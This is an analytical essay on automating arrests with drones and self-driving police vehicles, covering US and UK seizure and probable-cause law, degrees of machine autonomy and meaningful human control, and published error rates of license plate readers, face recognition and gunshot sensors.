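# Automated arrests by drones and self-driving police vehicles, and the question of meaningful human control

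## What an arrest is and which steps would have to be automated

To arrest someone is to take them into custody so that they will appear before a court. Police officers make arrests, but machines now do much of the surrounding work: drones fly to emergency calls, cameras read license plates, and robots patrol on their own. To automate the whole arrest, machines would have to detect, chase, stop and hold a person with no officer taking part.

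*Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) surveyed the machines that police departments in the United States use and the rules that might govern them. It found robots assisting in arrests but none conducting an arrest independently, and it did not list even brief street stops among the current uses of robots. The hardware has advanced since then, and Miami-Dade has tested a driverless patrol car. But an arrest involves several quite different acts, and a machine that performs one of them well may be useless for the next.

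### Stops, arrests and seizures

American law distinguishes a stop from an arrest by how much liberty the person loses and how strong the officer's reasons must be. In a stop, an officer briefly holds someone while asking questions. The officer must be able to state specific grounds for suspecting a crime, a standard called reasonable suspicion. In an arrest, the officer takes the person into custody. This requires probable cause, which means stronger grounds for believing that this person committed an offense.

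During a stop, officers may pat down the person's outer clothing, but they may not drag out the encounter. Isaacs and colleagues point out that the pat-down exists to protect the officer, so there is little reason to allow it when a robot makes the stop and its operator is miles away. The time limit would still matter because it protects the person stopped, who loses the same amount of time whether a human or a machine holds them.

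Stops and arrests are both seizures of the person under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The moment a seizure begins matters because the police need no grounds for one before then. The US Supreme Court considered that moment in *California v. Hodari D.* (1991). A group of youths in Oakland ran when they saw an unmarked police car, and an officer chased one of them on foot. Just before the officer tackled him, the boy threw away a small rock of crack cocaine. California had conceded that the officer lacked reasonable suspicion when he began the chase, so the Court had to decide whether the chase itself had already seized the boy, which would have made the cocaine the product of an unlawful seizure.

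Seven of the nine justices held that it had not. On their reading of the common law, an arrest requires either physical force or submission to a show of authority, so an officer who only shouts "Stop!" at someone who keeps running has not seized that person.

Thirty years later, in *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether force that fails to stop a person can be a seizure. State police had come to an apartment complex in Albuquerque with a warrant for another woman. Roxanne Torres, who by her own account took them for carjackers, drove off, and two officers fired 13 shots at her. Two hit her. She kept going, stole a car and reached a hospital 75 miles away, and the police arrested her the next day. The justices held, five to three, that the officers had seized her for the instant in which the bullets struck. Under the ruling, physical force applied to the body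 with intent to restrain is a seizure even if the person gets away and even if the force comes from a distance. The dissenters thought this confused an arrest with a battery, because seizing something had always meant taking possession of it.

The Court in *Torres* also recognized a third way to seize a person, besides force and submission, which is to end his or her freedom of movement. This happens when a driver crashes into a police roadblock, when officers ram a car off the road, or when someone locks a person in a room. The test in such cases, which comes from an earlier roadblock decision, is whether the person was stopped "by the very instrumentality set in motion or put in place" for that purpose. That wording does not require an officer to be operating the instrument.

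The tests from both cases apply fairly easily to robots, though neither case involved one. A drone that follows a running man has probably not seized him. If its loudspeaker orders him to halt and he halts, he has submitted, and the seizure begins there. A bullet fired from the drone to stop him would seize him on impact, even if he escaped. A driverless vehicle that pens in a man's car would seize him by control. Chemical weapons are harder to classify, because the Court expressly declined to say whether its rule covers pepper spray, flash-bang grenades or lasers. Police outside the United States have already mounted pepper spray on robots.

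Under *Torres*, the intent required for a seizure depends on whether the conduct "objectively manifests an intent to restrain", not on the officer's private motives. A court could therefore apply this test to a robot's conduct, or to that of the department that deployed it, even though a machine arguably has no intent. Accidental force is excluded, so a drone that loses power and falls on a suspect has injured him without seizing him. A software fault that makes a robot grab the wrong person is harder to classify, because the grab looks purposeful to a bystander even though an engineer would call it a malfunction.

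The rule in *Hodari D.* also matters more for machines than it did for the officer on foot. If a chase is not a seizure, the police need neither reasonable suspicion nor probable cause to begin one, however long it lasts. The majority recalled an earlier case in which police cars with flashing lights had pursued a driver for 20 miles, and it did not treat any part of that chase as a seizure. Fatigue and other calls limit how often officers will chase someone that far, but drones could take turns following a person. Long tracking from the air may raise the separate question of whether the police have conducted a search, but the law of seizure barely limits pursuit.

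### The arrest chain

The steps from first noticing a suspect to taking them into custody can be called the arrest chain. The last column of the table describes American practice, based mainly on what Isaacs and colleagues found in 2023.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who performs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | An emergency call, an officer's observation, camera images, a list of wanted people or vehicles | A possible suspect and a place | Callers and officers, with help from license plate readers, facial recognition and software that flags unusual events |
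| Decision | The alert, the facts behind it, any warrant | A judgment that there are, or are not, grounds for a stop or an arrest | An officer, or a judge who issues a warrant |
| Pursuit | The person's last known position and direction | Continued contact with the person, or a lost trail | Officers on foot and in cars; drones under an operator's control |
| Stopping | An order, a barrier or physical contact | A person who has submitted or can no longer leave | Officers |
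| Force | Resistance, flight or a threat, and a judgment about how much force is lawful | A person under restraint, injured, dead or still at large | Officers; in rare cases a robot under remote control |
| Custody | A person under restraint | A prisoner whom police have searched, informed of his or her rights and taken to a place of detention | Officers |

Real arrests do not follow this order. In Oakland the officer gave chase before he had any lawful ground for a stop. The Court noted that seeing the discarded rock during the chase, if he recognized it for what it was, gave him reasonable suspicion for the tackle a moment later. In Albuquerque police used force a day before they took the person into custody. Often officers use no force, because the person does as they ask. A system that ran the whole chain would therefore have to keep reconsidering its decision as new facts came in and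 be able to abandon the arrest, which requires more than passing a name from the detecting software to the pursuing drone.

Custody is the easiest step to underrate, because physically restraining the person is only a small part of it. Police who question a person in custody must first explain the right to silence and to a lawyer. Isaacs and colleagues argue that this duty should still apply if a robot makes the arrest, since the danger of coercion would be at least as great. Someone also has to notice if the prisoner is ill. The UN General Assembly's *Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials* (1979) requires officials to protect the health of people in their custody and to get them medical attention whenever they need it.

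### Robots and degrees of automation

The law has no settled definition of a robot. Isaacs and colleagues use a common one from the legal scholar Ryan Calo, in which a robot is a mechanical object that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, defines a police robot as one that does these things to perform a task that human officers have traditionally performed.

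The definition is still wide. It includes the remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016, although that robot could not make decisions of its own. It excludes a license plate reader on a pole, which senses and processes but moves nothing. Such a camera can still start the chain of steps that leads to an arrest, which is a reason to examine the whole chain and not only the machines that move.

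The term "police robot" therefore doesn't specify who makes the decisions. Sinclair's (2018) *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, which deals specifically with seizure and arrest, distinguishes remote, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes. For arrests, four degrees of autonomy work better than three, because "semi-autonomous" covers both a machine that waits for a person's approval and one that proceeds unless a person objects, and the difference matters to the person being arrested.

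According to Joh, the Chinese robot AnBot can patrol independently and can grab people with a mechanical arm when a remote operator commands it. Suppose a robot built like this comes across a man whose face resembles one on a wanted list.

- Under remote control, an operator in another place watches through the robot's camera, steers it to the man and works the arm.
- With a human in the loop, the robot drives up by itself, reports the match and waits. The arm cannot move until the operator approves.
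- With a human on the loop, the robot goes ahead and grabs the man, while the operator watches and can stop it.
- Under full automation the robot grabs him, and nobody has approved the act or is supervising it as it happens.

The actual AnBot falls at more than one point on this scale, because its driving is close to fully automated and its arm is not. Isaacs and colleagues likewise observe that a single police robot may need a pilot for one task, a supervisor for another and nobody for a third. A vehicle can therefore drive itself and still leave every decision about a person to an officer.

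The K5, a wheeled robot from the American company Knightscope, can patrol without supervision, but police officers still make the arrests. Knightscope claimed that arrests rose by 27% when police in Huntington Park, California, used the robot, yet the city's police chief admitted that there were not many examples of arrests made because of it. Isaacs and colleagues are rightly suspicious of the company's figures, which nobody had checked independently.

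Joh imagines a more advanced case, in which a self-driving police vehicle briefly detains someone "deemed suspicious" so that an officer miles away can question him. The driving and the stopping are both automated, but the example leaves open who judged the man suspicious. If the remote officer did, the vehicle only carries out the officer's decision. If the vehicle did, the decision is automated too, and the officer becomes involved only after the seizure has begun. Calling such a vehicle "autonomous" is therefore unhelpful without specifying which steps are automated.

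### Who holds the power of arrest

International standards also identify police by this power. The UN General Assembly's code defines law enforcement officials as all officers of the law, appointed or elected, who exercise police powers, "especially the powers of arrest or detention". *Use of Force by Law Enforcement Officials*, a chapter that collects the work of the UN Special Rapporteurs on unlawful killings, calls this an agreed international definition and stresses that it depends on function, so an individual who carries out law enforcement functions is a law enforcement official. Heyns, one of the rapporteurs, drew on this in 2016 when he wrote about states that hand such functions to private security companies.

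The same reasoning should apply to a contractor in a control room who orders a robot to hold someone, because the contractor is exercising a power of detention, whatever their job title. The definition fits full automation less well, because it refers to officers and individuals, and a robot is neither, even if it performs the same function. One can attribute that function to the people behind the robot, but the definition does not specify whether that means the chief who deployed it, the technician who configured it or the company that built it.

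Keeping a person in the chain does not by itself solve this problem. Joh warns that a human in the loop may mean little if the operator cannot tell how the robot reached its conclusion, and that a person overseeing dozens of robots may have no time to use a veto. This is the reason for the narrower term "meaningful human control", on which there are several competing theories. As a working definition, it is control by a person who has the information, time, authority and responsibility to make the decision. The operator of the patrol robot above, who sees a face match and a request for approval while the man is walking away, has the authority. Whether the operator also has the information and the time depends on what else is on the screen and how many other robots are waiting.

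## How machines pick out a suspect, and how often they are wrong

A machine starts the arrest chain by sending an alert, a message that something a sensor has picked up resembles something the police are looking for. The machine can send a false alert, or it can miss a wanted car that drives past. A department can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Requiring a closer resemblance before the software sends an alert reduces false alerts but increases misses. Misses are harder to count than false alerts because, without an alert, no officer goes to check.

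| Trigger | What the sensor picks up | What software or staff compare it with | What the police receive | What they still don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| License plate reader | A picture of a plate | A "hot list" of wanted plates | The plate, the place, the time and a photograph | Who is driving, and whether the listing is correct |
| Face recognition | A face in video or a still image | A watchlist or stored police photographs | One or more possible matches | Whether it is the same person, and whether there is still a reason to arrest them |
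| Gunshot sensor | A loud, sudden sound | Sounds typical of gunfire | A location and an estimated number of rounds | Whether it was a gun, and who fired it |
| Weapon-detecting camera | Shapes in video | Patterns learned from pictures of weapons | An image with the suspected weapon marked | Whether the weapon is real, and whether the person may lawfully carry it |
| Emergency call | A caller's words and location | The dispatch center's categories of incident | A type of incident and an address | Whether the caller is right |

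### License plate readers

A license plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate number into text and looks for it on the hot list. The list covers stolen vehicles, vehicles linked to other crimes and vehicles that may be carrying missing people. Readers may also log a car's make, color, dents and bumper stickers, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

License plate readers sometimes misread plates. The Roseville Police Department in California reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024. The department reports that none of the misreads led to a stop, because dispatchers and officers check the plate first. One car had set off false alerts so often that officers had learned to ignore its plate, so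 they might also ignore a correct alert if the car were stolen.

Flock Safety, which supplies the cameras, considers Roseville unusual. Carscoops reported in *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) that the company blames older hardware and the city's request for rear-facing cameras mounted higher and farther from traffic than it normally recommends. Flock's own accuracy figures, which Jalopnik also reports, range from 93% to 99%.

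The company's explanation is a reason for caution about drones. *Flock Aerodome Software Updates* (2025), a Flock Safety marketing page, describes how the company's drones read plates. The operator zooms in on a car, the software checks the plate against the hot lists, and a hit appears on the operator's screen. The page gives no error rate. TechSpot reports that the company's Alpha drone can read a plate from up to 2,000 feet away. If a high, distant camera on a pole misreads plates, a camera on a moving aircraft needs to be tested separately before anyone assumes that the figures for roadside cameras apply to it.

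Los Angeles has a much larger system and much less certain results. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General counted 210,568,103 plate reads in August and September 2025 (*Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field*, 2026). Cameras inside patrol cars produced alerts for 5,911 different plates. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles after these alerts. In another 161 cases, the camera matched the plate correctly, but the vehicle was not stolen.

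Press reports gave an error rate of 32.3%, calculated by dividing 161 by the sum of 161 and 337. Slashdot repeated that figure in *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*, along with a claim the inspector general did not make, that all 161 alerts ended with officers pulling over an innocent driver. The percentage is also a poor measure of the cameras, which came from Axon, not Flock, and had read all 161 plates correctly. It leaves out 4,575 plates logged as "no action taken", which the software also enters by default when an officer selects nothing. The inspector general warned that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did. They are good evidence that outdated records cause false alerts, but not of how often this happens.

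### Why a small error rate can produce mostly false alerts

Flock's 93% to 99% and Roseville's 29% may not contradict each other. If Flock's figure is the share of all plates that its cameras read correctly, it doesn't measure the share of alerts that are correct, which depends heavily on how rare wanted cars are.

To use invented numbers, suppose cameras read 100,000 plates in a day and 50 of those plates are wanted. The plate reader catches 95% of the 50 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

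- True alerts: 95% of 50, or about 48.
- False alerts: 0.1% of 99,950, or about 100.
- Share of alerts that are correct: 48 out of 148, or roughly one in three.

Most of this reader's alerts are wrong because only 50 of the 100,000 plates are wanted, so false matches outnumber correct ones even at a rate of one per thousand unwanted plates. If only 5 of the plates were wanted, about one alert in 22 would be correct.

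A second check that removes 95% of the false alerts and keeps all the true ones would leave about 5 false alerts beside the 48 true ones, so roughly nine in ten would be correct. This large gain depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. A person who looks at the photograph may notice that the software misread an 8 as a B, but a second copy of the same software would probably make the same mistake.

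### Face recognition

Police forces in Britain have published unusually detailed figures on face recognition. The software finds a face in an image, converts it to a numerical template and scores its similarity to others on file. The police set a threshold between 0 and 1, and the system discards any score below it, according to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

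Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. In early 2026, the Metropolitan Police in London used watchlists of about 16,800 people and a match threshold of 0.64, according to its own record, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). An officer who receives an alert compares the picture with the person and decides whether to speak to them.

In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's system produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force put the rate of false alerts at 0.0003% of more than three million faces and said that nobody had been arrested because of one. These are the force's own figures, but they are plausible, and the plate example helps to explain them. Roughly one passer-by in 1,500 set off a correct alert, so wanted people were about as common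 as wanted plates in that example, but the false-alert rate was some 300 times lower.

The London figures don't include how many people on the watchlist walked past without setting off an alert. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, which summarizes a test of a rival system, distinguishes the true positive rate (how often the system identifies someone who is on the watchlist) from the false positive rate (how often it wrongly identifies someone who is not). A strict threshold lowers the false positive rate but may also lower the true positive rate. POST cites a finding that the error rate of live systems rises by up to 9.3% outside a testing environment, and lists crowds, poor images and partly covered faces among the causes.

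The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, began a facial recognition trial in London stations in February 2026. By June they had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The group campaigns against the technology and was citing the newspaper Metro. The false alert rate was about 0.0003% of faces scanned, the same as on London's streets, even though more than 99% of the street alerts were correct. A single alert is very little evidence, and the trial's figures don't show whether wanted people stayed away or the cameras missed them. Still, a force that adopts another force's software can't assume that the same share of its alerts will be correct.

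Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people, the BBC reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Both points are fair, but ten errors are also too few to show that the system treats all races alike.

An independent test of searches of stored photographs gave much clearer results. Detectives in Britain compare a face from a source such as a doorbell camera with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month. The UK's National Physical Laboratory, or NPL (2025), tested the software, version 5.5 of a program from Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, when the right person was among the stored photographs, the program returned that person in over 99% of searches at the setting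 police use.

In searches for someone who was *not* among the photographs, which that result does not cover, the program did much worse for some groups than for others. Eastern Eye quotes the laboratory's results at a lower setting: the program wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times that for white subjects. POST reports that the rate for Black women reached 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8.

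When police choose a setting, they are partly choosing how many suspects to see. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed for a system they knew was biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Cognitec, the system's vendor, told Biometric Update that later versions are more accurate and much less biased. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm that, in independent tests, showed no significant difference between groups at some settings.

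The Home Office treats search results as intelligence rather than evidence, and requires trained staff to compare the faces. Whether that protects people depends on the staff as much as the software.

### Gunshot sensors

Gunshot detection involves no list of suspects, and there is often no way to find out afterwards whether an alert was right. ShotSpotter, a system that SoundThinking sells to cities, uses wireless sensors spread over a neighborhood. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) describes how the sensors capture loud, impulsive sounds and a central service filters out those that are clearly not gunshots and triangulates the location. Company staff review the remaining sounds before an alert goes to the police.

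Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, studied the first 18 months of ShotSpotter in three small zones of Fayetteville, North Carolina. They counted an alert as confirmed if police records contained any supporting evidence, such as a shell casing, a witness, an arrest or an offense report. They confirmed 183 of the 771 alerts that came without a 911 call (23.7%) and 137 of the 204 that came with one (67.2%).

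Some of the other three-quarters of the sensor-only alerts may have been real gunfire, since someone can fire a gun and leave no casing or witness behind. Gettleman and Kendall say they cannot distinguish such cases from fireworks or a backfiring car with their data. Still, officers who went to a sensor-only alert usually found nothing to confirm it, and that is the relevant figure for a machine that had to decide whether to detain a person nearby.

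The manufacturer, ShotSpotter, commissioned an audit from Edgeworth Analytics (2022), which put the system's accuracy for 2019 and 2020 far higher, at 97.59%. The company calculates that rate starting from possible errors that its clients report, so an alert that leads officers to an empty street would apparently count as correct if nobody reported it as a mistake. The 97.59% and the 23.7% therefore measure different things, and neither refutes the other, but only the 23.7% is based on what police recorded at the scene.

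Older audits are broadly consistent with the Fayetteville results. In the eight months of 2022 and 2023 that New York City's comptroller examined, 80% to 92% of ShotSpotter alerts were not confirmed as shootings, ASIS International reported. The city's contract did little to address this because its performance standard focused on missed shootings, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. A rival system from Flock did somewhat better in San José, California, in 2023, when the city confirmed half of the system's 123 alerts as gunfire, according to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024).

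The sensors also miss shootings. In Durham, North Carolina, ShotSpotter sent an alert for 26 of 52 serious incidents, while people reported 50 of them to 911, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*.

### Emergency calls and cameras that look for weapons

Callers noticed most of Durham's serious shootings, but they are not reliable either. In Fayetteville, 18.0% of gunfire calls without a sensor alert led to an incident number, which the police assign when they open a report. The share was 17.8% for sensor alerts without a call and 49.1% when both came in together. Combining the two resembles the second check in the plate example, since microphones and callers tend to make different mistakes. But Gettleman and Kendall caution that incidents which produce both a call and an alert may just be more serious.

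A caller's mistake can have serious consequences once the dispatcher has typed it in. TechSpot repeats a story from Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, about a woman at a gas station near Dallas who reported a man pacing with what she believed was a gun. In Langley's account, a drone arrived within a minute, and its camera showed that the man was holding a lighter. Langley tells the story to sell drones, and nobody seems to have checked it, but it illustrates the danger of relying on the call type. A system that launches a drone or chooses a level of force because a call is labeled "man with a gun" would treat one person's interpretation of what she saw from a distance as fact.

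Software that looks for weapons in camera images is meant to replace the caller. Developers train it on pictures of guns, and it sends an alert when part of an image looks similar enough to one. It could mistake a lighter for a gun as easily as the woman at the gas station did. As in the plate example, a very low error rate per person can still mean that most alerts are false, set off by objects such as phones and umbrellas, because few of the people who walk past a camera are armed. Even a correct detection may reveal no crime, since many places allow people to carry guns in public.

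Police can also search camera images for people by description. Departments have used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to search for people using descriptions such as "person on skateboard", according to records reviewed by the news site 404 Media and cited in Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026). A match to such a loose description gives police somewhere to look but doesn't identify anyone.

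### Accurate matches to wrong records

Better cameras and microphones would fix many of these errors, but not errors in the records the machines rely on. In 2026 police in Minnesota tracked and detained a motoring journalist who was test-driving a Range Rover with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM. The stolen plates they were looking for read 34 03 DTM. According to the journalist's account, which Schneier reproduces, someone had entered the stolen plates on the hot list as 34 DTM, without the small number in the middle. Any car from the manufacturer's press fleet with the same pattern could set off an alert, and four others did so in Minnesota that week.

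Flock maintained that its software had worked correctly. The software sends an alert when a plate contains the characters on the list, even if it also contains others, because police sometimes know only part of a plate. That rule is sensible for a detective who expects several candidates, but bad for an officer or a machine about to stop a particular car.

Records that were once right also go out of date. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General explains that a plate can stay on a hot list after police have recovered the car, if nobody updates the record promptly. Among the lists that Los Angeles officers use, the city police department's manual entries expire after three days, but the county sheriff's do not expire automatically. A plate stays in the state's database until someone finds the car and the agency that entered the plate removes it. Cameras across the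 state may therefore read a plate correctly and still flag the car as stolen after its owner has got it back. Similarly, if a court withdraws a warrant but the name stays on the watchlist, a correct face match will lead police to someone who is no longer wanted.

A short expiry date limits this damage, but it also drops cars that are still missing. Roseville's dispatchers instead call the agency that listed the plate to ask whether it is still wanted. That should catch many outdated entries, but not necessarily those that were wrong from the start. In *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*, Landes describes how police kept stopping a driver, Kyle Dausman, because a clerk had confused two similar plates. Local officers knew of the mistake but could not remove him from the state's database.

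Even a correct and current record may concern the wrong car or the wrong event. Thieves put plates from ordinary cars on stolen ones, and Los Angeles officers found 24 stolen plates on vehicles that nobody had reported stolen. A plate reader identifies only the plate, so police have to assume that it belongs to the car. A camera near a shooting can show that a car passed by, but not that anyone in it was involved. Police in Richmond, Virginia, towed a woman's car after a Flock hit wrongly placed it near a recent shooting, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a group that campaigns against such surveillance. Even a correct hit would not have linked her to the shooting.

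A correct face match is not always grounds for arrest. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 correct alerts led to only 962 arrests, because its watchlist includes people who are free but under court-imposed conditions. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, the force stopped 30 registered sex offenders after face matches, three of whom were breaking their conditions.

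## Whether a machine can decide that someone should be arrested

An alert gives police a reason to look at someone, but whether they may arrest that person is a separate judgment. It raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a machine's output can supply probable cause, whether a person has to believe that there is probable cause, and who has the legal power to make the arrest. In the United States, roughly speaking, a machine's output can sometimes supply probable cause, the requirement that a person believe it exists is less clear than one might expect, and the power to arrest belongs to a human being.

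### Alerts as probable cause

Police may base an arrest on facts from many kinds of sources, including victims, informants, databases and dogs. Dogs are the closest precedent for machines because they also cannot explain their alerts.

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a police dog named Aldo alerted at a truck's door handle, and an officer searched the truck. He found ingredients for methamphetamine but none of the drugs that Aldo had learned to detect. Florida's highest court wanted records of how Aldo's earlier alerts in the field had turned out. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to require such records. If a genuine organization has tested and certified a dog in a controlled setting, a court can presume that its alert provides probable cause to search. The defendant may then challenge the test or argue that something about the particular alert made it unreliable.

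The reasoning behind this rule fits machines poorly, though companies that sell face recognition would welcome it. The justices distrusted field records because a dog that alerts to an apparently empty car may have smelled drugs that somebody had already removed. With a plate reader, anyone can check an alert by comparing the photograph with the text. Controlled tests can also make a machine seem more reliable than it is. A certificate could correctly state that the plate reader in the earlier worked example caught 95% of wanted plates, yet only about a third of its alerts were right.

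Whether one in three is enough is unclear, because the Court has always declined to put a number on probable cause. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it and arrested all three when none would say whose it was. The Court upheld the arrest of one of them because the men could well have been in the drug business together. The ruling may not mean that a one-in-three chance is enough for a plate reader's alert, since the drivers behind false alerts have nothing to do with one another or with the crime.

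*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) concerned an alert that nobody had properly checked. Late one night in 2009, a plate reader misread the plate on Denise Green's dark Lexus as that of a stolen vehicle. The dispatcher told officers that the stolen vehicle was a gray truck. A sergeant then followed Green but compared only the first three characters of her plate before he and others stopped her with guns drawn, according to the ACLU's *San Francisco Woman Pulled Out of Car at Gunpoint*. As many as six officers took part. They handcuffed her and forced her to her knees although she complied, according to Willamette Law Online's *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014).

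A federal judge threw out Green's lawsuit, ruling that the officers had made a good-faith mistake. The appeals court reinstated it and held that a jury should decide whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, according to ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*. EFF took the decision to mean that an alert without human verification is not enough to pull someone over, but the court decided only that a reasonable jury could find this stop unlawful.

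The case doesn't show that a human must do the check, either. The officers skipped an easy comparison that software could make. Software could also distinguish a Lexus sedan from a truck.

In other cases, the doubt is whether the record applies to the person stopped. The deputy in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) looked up a pickup truck's plate, learned that the owner's license had been revoked, and stopped the truck on the assumption that the owner was driving. The Supreme Court held that the deputy had reasonable suspicion, a standard that allows officers to make "commonsense judgments". The American Constitution Society's *The Originalist Road Not Taken in Kansas v. Glover* treats the case as one about police reliance on electronic databases. The deputy typed in the plate by hand, but a plate reader could run the same check on every passing car.

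The Court added that the suspicion would disappear if the officer knew that the owner was in his sixties and could see that the driver was in her twenties. A system that acts on the plate without checking the driver would miss the fact that makes the stop unlawful.

A court may never examine whether the machine is reliable. In March 2020 an officer in Westchester County, New York, stopped a driver named David Zayas, ostensibly for speeding. The law professor Barry Friedman said in a lecture that the real reason was that an algorithm had classified him as a drug trafficker based on his movements and criminal record (The Stanford Daily, *Legal scholar calls for regulation of data-driven surveillance in policing*, 2025). Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a genuine traffic offense justifies a stop whatever the officer's motive. Prosecutors can therefore defend such a stop by proving the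 speeding, without proving that the algorithm works.

### Whether a person must form the belief

Radar guns have long given police facts, such as a car's speed. In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, Rich (2016) examines programs that use facts to infer that someone is probably involved in crime, which only humans used to do.

American law has surprisingly few rules that would prevent a machine from deciding that someone should be arrested. Under *Devenpeck v. Alford* (2004), an arrest is lawful if the facts known to the officer would give a reasonable officer probable cause, whatever the officer actually thought. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an officer may stop someone based on another department's bulletin without knowing the reasons for it, provided that the other department had good ones. A police department could argue that an algorithm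 takes the place of whoever issued the bulletin. But someone must eventually be able to tell a court what the reasons were, and a complex model may produce only a score. The Supreme Court has likewise held in drug-courier cases that fitting a profile adds nothing to the facts that make up the profile, and that a court has to weigh those facts for itself.

The United Kingdom is stricter. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that under an arrest power requiring reasonable suspicion, the arresting constable must personally suspect the person, and a superior's order to make the arrest is not enough. This rules out full automation. It is only a modest obstacle to arrests by a constable who reads an alert and believes it, because the Lords accepted a suspicion that the constable in *O'Hara* had formed from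 a briefing.

Experience is the one aspect of an officer's mind that American courts do consider. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the case that first allowed brief stops on reasonable suspicion, a Cleveland detective had watched two men take turns walking past a store and peering in, about a dozen times in all. The Court stressed his 30 years of experience with thieves in that neighborhood. Judges have since deferred to trained officers who find behavior suspicious when it would look innocent to anyone else. In *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers*, Simmons (2020) starts from this case to think about automated police.

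Joh (2019), in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, argues that automation undermines the reason judges defer to police officers, which is the officers' expertise. She compares officers to metalworkers, who became machine operators when machines took over the skilled work. An officer who stops people because software has flagged them uses little of the expertise that impressed the Court in *Terry*, and may gradually lose it.

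A critic of deference might reply that this is not entirely a loss, because a detective's 30 years of experience are hard to test, whereas a department can compare an algorithm's predictions with what officers actually found. Joh suggests that heavier use of algorithms might push the Supreme Court to reconsider its refusal to quantify reasonable suspicion and probable cause. But testing depends on courts asking for the results. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, an article about predictive policing at the US border, doubts that courts will recognize the problem, because a prediction resembles things they already accept, such as an informant's tip or an officer's description of a "high-crime" area. It warns that flawed predictions would then skew officers' judgment and dilute the standard. That worry is reasonable, given that the justices in *Harris* were content with a certificate.

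### Who may make the arrest

Even perfect probable cause does not give a machine the power to arrest anyone, because the law gives that power only to people. Section 836 of California's Penal Code lists the circumstances in which a "peace officer may arrest a person". In England and Wales, section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lists those in which "a constable may arrest without a warrant". California also allows private persons, not just police, to make some arrests.

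If a robot in California seized somebody today, the seizure could be lawful only as the act of a person who used the robot, much as an officer uses handcuffs. That argument is much harder to make when no officer knew of the seizure than when an officer looked at the facts and approved it, because the test under the statute is whether the officer had probable cause. A legislature could rewrite the statute, and the Fourth Amendment doesn't expressly prevent that, because it prohibits unreasonable seizures without specifying who must carry out reasonable ones. Some data-protection laws, however, restrict decisions in which no person takes part.

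### The judge before and after the arrest

With a warrant, a judge rather than the officer decides whether there is probable cause. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Supreme Court also allowed court clerks without law degrees to issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances. Whoever issues the warrant must be neutral and detached from the police, and capable of deciding whether probable cause exists.

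Software could arguably meet this test's requirement of competence, since no law degree is needed. But a program that the police bought, or that learned from police records, is hardly detached from the police. The Tampa clerks, by contrast, worked for the court under a judge's supervision.

Machines are more likely to apply for warrants than to issue them. *Rethinking the Fourth Amendment in the Age of Supercomputers* (Reid, 2017) follows an imaginary robot, Officer Joe Roboto, through a marijuana case. After a neighbor complains of a smell, the robot subpoenas the electricity bills of five houses and finds one that is unusually high. It uses the bill to get permission for thermal imaging, which shows heat in the basement, and uses that heat to get permission for a camera on a telephone pole. It then identifies visitors by their license plates and faces. Within a week it has grounds for an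 arrest, while a human officer might still be waiting for the utility company to send the bills.

A court order or subpoena authorizes each step in Reid's story. This worries her because she thinks warrants restrain the police partly by being a nuisance to obtain. An officer has to stop investigating, write out the grounds and take them to a magistrate. If a robot can do this in minutes, police will seek more warrants, and each one may restrain them less. Reid suggests that a robot could search public websites by itself but should have strict human supervision when it drafts a warrant application.

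The Fourth Amendment already provides part of that supervision by requiring an "Oath or affirmation" in support of every warrant. Under present practice a person has to swear to the facts, and the protection depends on whether that person has checked them. The judge's time may be a tighter limit than the officer's, since a judge who receives a hundred complete and well-written applications in a day still has to read them.

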